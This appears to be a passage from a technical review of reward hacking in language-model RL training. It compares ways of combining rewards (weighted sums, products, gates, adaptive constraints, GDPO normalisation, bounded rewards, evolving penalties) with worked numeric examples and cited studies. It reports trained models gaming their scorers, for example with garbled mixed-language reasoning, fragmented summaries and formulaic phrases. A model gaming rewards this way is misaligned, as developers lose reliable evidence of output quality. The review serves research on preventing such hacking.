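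A consistency reward, which is meant to prevent language mixing, can itself be hacked. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a method that combines a pass-or-fail language detector with a reward from a stronger model that judges the reasoning. The trained model often wrote poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. In the paper's Thai example, successive lines begin with the same Thai fragment and continue with garbled formulas. This language is much worse than R1-Zero's, which switched languages only occasionally.

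Language consistency is also only one part of readability. A trace written entirely in English can still skip steps or repeat the same reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a trace can be coherent from line to line yet omit reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. It also notes that studies define legibility differently. Reports that reasoning has become more readable are therefore hard to compare.

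### Which blind spot leads to which loss

| Scorer | What it left unchecked | What training produced | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Grammar and the words between matches | Sentence fragments | Likelihood loss, or BERTScore as the reward |
| Translation quality score | The requested language, and repeated or added text | Wrong language, doubled translations | Language check and word alignment |
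| Grammar parser | Variety of wording | Less varied text in one run, weaker prediction of ordinary prose in another | Diversity term |
| Final-answer check | Everything before the answer | Mixed languages, poor readability | Consistency reward and supervised examples |

In each case, the kind of damage matches what the scorer fails to detect, though the evidence for the parser is thin. The amount of damage depends on other factors, such as the starting model and the training setup. Wrong-language translations spread easily because the starting model already wrote many of them. The model trained on ROUGE-L was a small recurrent network, with no KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point.

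ROUGE-L is the most similar of these scorers to an entailment classifier. Both reward words shared with another text and can fail to penalise bad grammar. Yet Roit and colleagues' largest summariser remained readable when trained on entailment alone, while the ROUGE-trained summarisers did not. Roit and colleagues' later experiment also used a much stronger starting model, a KL penalty and summaries of only one sentence. Training the same summariser on ROUGE-L, with the same penalty, would show how much of the difference was due to the scorer.

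## Ways of combining several rewards

If a scorer ignores fluency, the obvious fix is to add a second scorer that measures it. The developer then needs a rule for combining the two scores into one training signal. Even with the same two scorers, the choice of rule can determine whether training favours a readable answer or barely readable text.

### Sums and products

The usual rule is a *weighted sum*:

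> reward = w₁ × entailment + w₂ × fluency

Adding two scores together lets a gain on one make up for a loss on the other at a fixed rate. Suppose output X scores 0.95 on entailment and 0.10 on fluency, while output Y scores 0.50 on both. With both weights at 0.5, X gets 0.525 and Y gets 0.50, so training favours X, even though people can hardly read it. If the weights add up to 1, Y scores higher only when the entailment weight is below about 0.47.

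A *product* makes each score count in proportion to the other:

> reward = entailment × fluency

Under the product, X gets 0.095 and Y gets 0.25. The combination rule matters in DPO too, because it determines which output the developer labels as chosen. A developer who drops pairs whose rewards differ by less than 0.1 would discard this pair under the sum, but keep it under the product with Y as the chosen output.

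In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 to rewrite news in simpler language. Their reward was the product of scores for fluency, simplicity and *salience*, which measures how much of the original a second model can reconstruct from the rewrite. They chose a product because it drops sharply when any one score does. Without the fluency score, the model wrote "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of.." It scattered full stops because short sentences raise the simplicity score. With all three scores, it rewrote the same passage in ordinary English.

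A weakness of multiplying rewards is that when one score is close to zero, improving the other barely raises the product. At an entailment score of 0.056, the starting average in Bao and colleagues' study, raising fluency from 0.50 to 0.90 adds only about 0.02. And if one scorer wrongly gives a good output zero, the product is zero however high the other scores are.

Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks outputs in the same order as multiplying them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) similarly transforms the rewards before adding them, so that an output has to do well on each one, like a logical "and". This beat a plain sum even when the trained model had moved little from the SFT model. There is little reward hacking at that stage, so the paper attributes the gain to the "and" effect.

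### Adding fluency to the three-output example

Suppose the answer-repeating snippet in the three-output example repeats the correct option several times and has words missing. A fluency scorer gives it 0.20 and the other two outputs 0.90. The table shows the snippet's share when the reward is the entailment score plus a weighted fluency score.

| Weight on fluency | Snippet's share, β = 0.1 | Snippet's share, β = 0.05 |
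|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 11.2% | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 30.9% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A weight of 0.5 looks adequate at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.05 the snippet still makes up nearly a third of outputs. The snippet has the highest total reward until the weight passes 0.93, so at any lower weight it will make up most outputs if the KL penalty is weak enough.

Averaging the two scores halves the entailment gap between outputs, which has the same effect as doubling β. At β = 0.1, that alone would cut the snippet's share to 2.7%, even if all three outputs were equally fluent. A researcher who averages in a second reward and finds less hacking should therefore compare the result with that of a stronger KL penalty alone.

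If the snippet is one grammatical sentence, it should score 0.90 for fluency like the others, and adding the fluency score changes nothing at any weight. If the scorer slightly favours short sentences and gives the snippet 0.95, the snippet's share would rise from 42% to 55% at a weight of 1. Multiplying the scores doesn't help either, because the snippet still has by far the highest product. The developer needs a scorer that checks whether the text explains anything.

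### Gates

A *hard gate* sets a minimum that an output has to reach:

> reward = entailment if fluency is at least t, otherwise 0

With t = 0.4, X gets zero and Y gets 0.50. Extra fluency above the threshold adds no reward, so fluency can fall to just over t during training, as happened with M-Thinker's language detector. A gate also doesn't help a model that is far below the threshold, because if all the outputs in a GRPO group fail, they all get zero and the group produces no update.

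Gates suit properties with a clear yes or no, such as whether a translation is in the requested language. Laban and colleagues added two gates to their product of rewards. A rewrite scored zero if it was less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the original, or if it named a person, place or organisation that wasn't in the original. They admit that the second rule is crude, since a human editor might reasonably replace "La Paz" with "Bolivia".

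### Constraints with an adaptive weight

A *constraint* sets a target for a score and lets training find the weight. To get the highest average entailment score with an average fluency of at least θ, training maximises

> average entailment + μ × (average fluency − θ)

and adjusts μ as it goes. The weight rises while fluency is below the target and falls, though never below zero, while fluency is above it. With a target of 0.90, an average fluency of 0.80 and a step size of 0.5, one adjustment raises μ by 0.05.

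The constraint applies only to the average, so a model that writes perfectly fluent text 90% of the time and garble the rest still meets a target of 0.90.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop optimisation before a reward became misleading. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the generated reply matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They treated an average of other automatic metrics, covering wording and diversity, as the true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell, and they called the turning point the *proxy point*. The best pair of targets for the two rewards together differed from the proxy points found separately, which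 they attribute to correlation between the rewards.

Their best method held both rewards at their joint proxy points while keeping the model as close as possible to the reference model. It beat a fixed weighted sum and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Finding the right targets took either ten training runs or a search within a single run, and both required repeated access to the measure of true quality. Developers usually rely on an entailment score because they have no such measure that they can query often.

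### Alternating rewards

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to alternate between rewards from one training batch to the next. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used this method to train a small recurrent summariser on CNN and Daily Mail articles, alternating between an entailment score and a version of ROUGE-L that gives important words more weight.

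Their entailment classifier compared each generated sentence with the human-written summary. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so they multiplied the score by a length ratio:

> entailment reward = average entailment score × (tokens in the summary / tokens in the reference)

This is an early defence against shortening, but the published formula has no upper limit. A summary twice as long as the reference gets double the reward for the same entailment score, which could encourage padding.

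Annotators found Pasunuru and Bansal's summaries more readable than those of an earlier summariser in 54 of 100 comparisons and less readable in 33. This is weak evidence for alternating between rewards, because Pasunuru and Bansal also mixed in the likelihood loss throughout, as Paulus and colleagues had done, and the annotators did not rate any model trained on a single reward.

Over many small updates, alternating two rewards has much the same effect as adding them, weighted by how often each is used. A reward with larger numbers still produces larger updates unless the developer rescales it. During an entailment batch, the model also receives no penalty for unreadable output. *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) replaced the fixed schedule with an algorithm that picks the next reward according to the estimated gain from each.

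### Scale and normalisation

When GRPO trains on a sum of rewards, each reward's influence depends on how much it varies within a group of outputs, so it can differ greatly from the weight the developer set. For example, if entailment scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and fluency scores 0.02, fluency has about a tenth of entailment's influence when the two are weighted equally.

*GDPO*, a variant of GRPO from Nvidia, deals with this by normalising each reward separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compare two ways of computing the advantage:

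> Summed GRPO: A = normalise(r₁ + r₂)
>
> GDPO: A = normalise(r₁) + normalise(r₂)

GDPO normalises rewards using GRPO's usual advantage formula, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Take a group of two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards. The first output fails both. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference:

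| Second output | Its advantage, summed GRPO | Its advantage, GDPO before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one reward | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Passes both rewards | +0.71 | +1.41 |

GDPO rewards the better output more strongly, but it doesn't make training favour balanced outputs. In a group containing only X and Y, X scores higher on entailment and Y on fluency. Each gets an advantage of +0.71 on one reward and −0.71 on the other, for a total of zero. Summed GRPO would give X +0.71 for its lead of 0.025, so a tie is an improvement, but multiplying the rewards would have favoured Y. In the earlier group of eight, with seven fluent explanations and one snippet, suppose the snippet is badly written and the explanations are equally fluent. The snippet's positive advantage on entailment then cancels its negative advantage on fluency, however bad the writing is. The developer would have to give fluency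 the larger weight for the snippet to be penalised.

Liu and colleagues also describe a group of three outputs in which two pass only the first reward and the third passes only the second. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the advantages would all be zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel out.

#### Experiments with GDPO

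Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with separate rewards for the right call and the right format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with summed GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is a simpler way to preserve the size of differences, but it led to 0% correct format.

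One mathematics experiment rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The model scored 29.4% on the AIME competition problems after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO on the summed rewards. It had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mainly preserved accuracy while making the responses much shorter.

The length reward was easier to maximise, and both methods nearly did so within about 100 updates, while accuracy dropped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a clearer effect. Under GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

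Fluency may likewise be the easier reward to earn for a model that already writes well. Rewarding fluency only when entailment is high would stop the model from earning that reward with well-written but irrelevant text. But X would still receive its entailment reward, so a developer worried about broken language would need to reward entailment only when fluency is high.

#### A language-quality reward in image captioning

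Separate normalisation also helped in two studies of images. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator on two rewards: a checklist score for how well the image follows the prompt, and PickScore, a model of which images people like. Training with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

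Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) address fluency more directly in *BalCapRL*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to describe images, with rewards for correct details, coverage of a reference caption and language quality. A language model scored language quality based on clarity, fluency and coherence. In the table, DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well another model can answer questions from the caption, and CapArena compares captions in pairs. Higher is better on all three.

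| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Three rewards, normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Three rewards, summed first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| No language-quality reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Without the language-quality reward, the two content scores improved slightly, but CapArena fell by 39 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that training needs an explicit reward for language. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that reward, because removing it also removed their length limit, which withholds the reward from captions less than half or more than twice the reference's length. When they kept the reward but raised the upper limit to three times the reference's length, CapArena fell to −62.7. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from controlling length.

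### Bounding a reward

A developer can also limit how much any one score contributes. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend

> reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the scorer's rating of the output and r_ref is its rating of a reference answer to the same prompt. The function σ is steep near zero and then flattens. Moving from level with the reference to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to the reward, while moving from 5 points above to 10 adds less than 0.01. The model gains most while it is still close to its starting point, where the scorer is more reliable.

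Fu and colleagues tested the bounded reward on Gemma2-2B, using a preference reward model whose scores have no upper limit. With the raw reward, the score kept rising while the model's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell. Clipping the reward or rescaling it by its running mean and standard deviation didn't prevent this. The model trained with the bounded reward had the highest win rate at the end of training. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough, so the method mainly gives developers more time to stop training before it happens.

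An entailment probability already has an upper limit, and σ is almost a straight line between 0 and 1, so applying σ would do little more than rescale the score. Capping the score would have a larger effect. If the developer counts entailment only up to 0.50, the snippet in the three-output example beats the explanation by 0.20 instead of 0.65. At β = 0.1, the snippet's share falls from 42% to 0.8% without a second scorer. However, a good explanation then gains nothing by raising its entailment above 0.50.

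### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues combined three rewards in their work on factual answers. If an answer contains T claims and web evidence supports F of them, its reward is

> F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

The terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. Answers in the wrong format get −1. The 1 added to the denominator of the first fraction avoids division by zero but also favours longer answers. An answer with one claim, which is correct, scores 0.50 on this term, while an answer with 50 correct claims out of 50 scores 0.98. This may be why training on precision alone increased the number of correct facts.

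The table gives averages over six test collections. GPT-4o judged the win rates against the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Reward | Precision | Correct facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
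| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

A true but irrelevant statement improves both precision and detail. The relevance reward corrected for this only while the weight on detail was small. At λ = 0.1, the model wrote far more facts and GPT-4o again preferred the original answers.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 correct facts adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which seems too little to explain a fall of almost seven points in the win rate. No human readers checked the answers. Still, the small Llama model was the judge in training and GPT-4o was the evaluator, so the gain from the relevance reward isn't just a result of using the same model for both.

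The relevance judge compares whole answers, so it could also penalise bad writing, though Chen and colleagues did not measure that. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar design, with a preference model meant to keep factual answers readable, plus a format reward and a length penalty.

### Penalties written during training

All these methods require the developer to know in advance what might go wrong. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead add penalties as problems appear. Their method, *Dynalize*, uses the reward

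> reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of current penalties that apply)

Every five training updates, the large language model GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent outputs with their scores and labels showing which ones training is making more likely. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage and proposes a penalty for one of them. The habit has to appear in answers to at least two prompts, and another check discards duplicates. A smaller model then tests every new output against the list of penalties. A penalty drops off the list once none of the sampled outputs triggers it.

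The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reply as a counsellor and to write short stories. The table shows scores on outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

| Training | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, updates 150–200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, updates 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

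Without penalties, the reward-model score ended higher on both tasks, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". Neither pattern is an error in a single text, so a fluency scorer that scores one output at a time would miss both. Dynalize's largest gain in counselling was in the rating for natural replies without repeated or formulaic phrasing, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66.

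GLM 5.2 also judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores may have favoured replies without the habits it had penalised. But the gap was almost the same when Kimi K3 judged the replies instead: 3.59 for the reward model alone and 4.05 with Dynalize.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs that penalised the habits they had found. They trained a new counselling model with the corrected scores. Its benchmark results again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that Dynalize found this time were new, so the correction had shifted the reward hacking to other habits.

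Dynalize can't penalise a habit until it appears in several outputs, and running a judge on every output requires extra computation. The main reward in these experiments was a model of human preferences, which probably rewards good writing to some extent. An entailment score rewards it much less, so the penalties would have more to correct.

### When scorers share a blind spot

The main objection to combining rewards is that the added scorer may fail on the same text as the first. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that training on the average of many reward models gives nearly the same result as training on the true reward, provided the models' errors average out to zero. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, and the effect of these errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

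Suppose the snippet deserves a score of 0.10, and a set of entailment classifiers overrates it by 0.60 on average. Averaging their scores removes the differences between the classifiers, but the snippet still scores 0.70. If the explanation's score stays at 0.30, the snippet gets about 6% of outputs at β = 0.1 and 77% at β = 0.05.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models reduced hacking, and that it worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some hacking remained even with separate pretraining because all the models made similar errors.

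Scorers that measure different properties can also reward the same bad output. In an explanation, repeating the correct option preserves the entailment and lowers perplexity, so a reward that combines entailment with low perplexity could favour repetition more strongly than entailment alone. Sentences copied from a source usually score well on both factual support and fluency, as do vague sentences such as "A song was released." Counting repeated phrases would help detect repetition, but detecting vague sentences requires a test of content.

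Adding a scorer can also create new shortcuts. Laban and colleagues first measured fluency by the probability that a fixed language model gives the text. They warn that the model in training can learn to exploit such a scorer, for example by altering capitalisation, so they added a classifier that distinguishes real paragraphs from generated ones and kept retraining it on new outputs. In *BalCapRL*, a caption detail counted as correct only if a person could point to it in the image. Without that rule, the model filled its captions with fluent comments on mood and artistic effect. Similarly, when Pham and colleagues tried penalising copying, refusals replaced the copied text.

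Two scorers are complementary if each gives low scores to the bad outputs that the other overrates. A low correlation between two scorers on ordinary text doesn't show that they are complementary, because the bad outputs that one of them overrates may be as rare as one in a thousand.

A result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a more direct test. At the optimum of training on entailment, the change in average fluency is

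> Cov( fluency, exp(entailment/β) / average of exp(entailment/β) )

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference model's outputs. A developer can estimate the change before any training by sampling outputs, weighting each one by exp(entailment/β), and subtracting the ordinary average fluency from the weighted average. For the badly written snippet at β = 0.1, the formula predicts a fall from 0.90 to about 0.6.

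The estimate depends on finding the rare outputs with very large weights. A sample of 100 would probably miss the snippet, and the estimate would then show no loss. A developer can look for such outputs by sampling hundreds of answers per prompt and having people read those with the highest combined reward. Changing a scorer's weight or adding a scorer changes which outputs rank highest, so the developer needs to repeat this check after each change.
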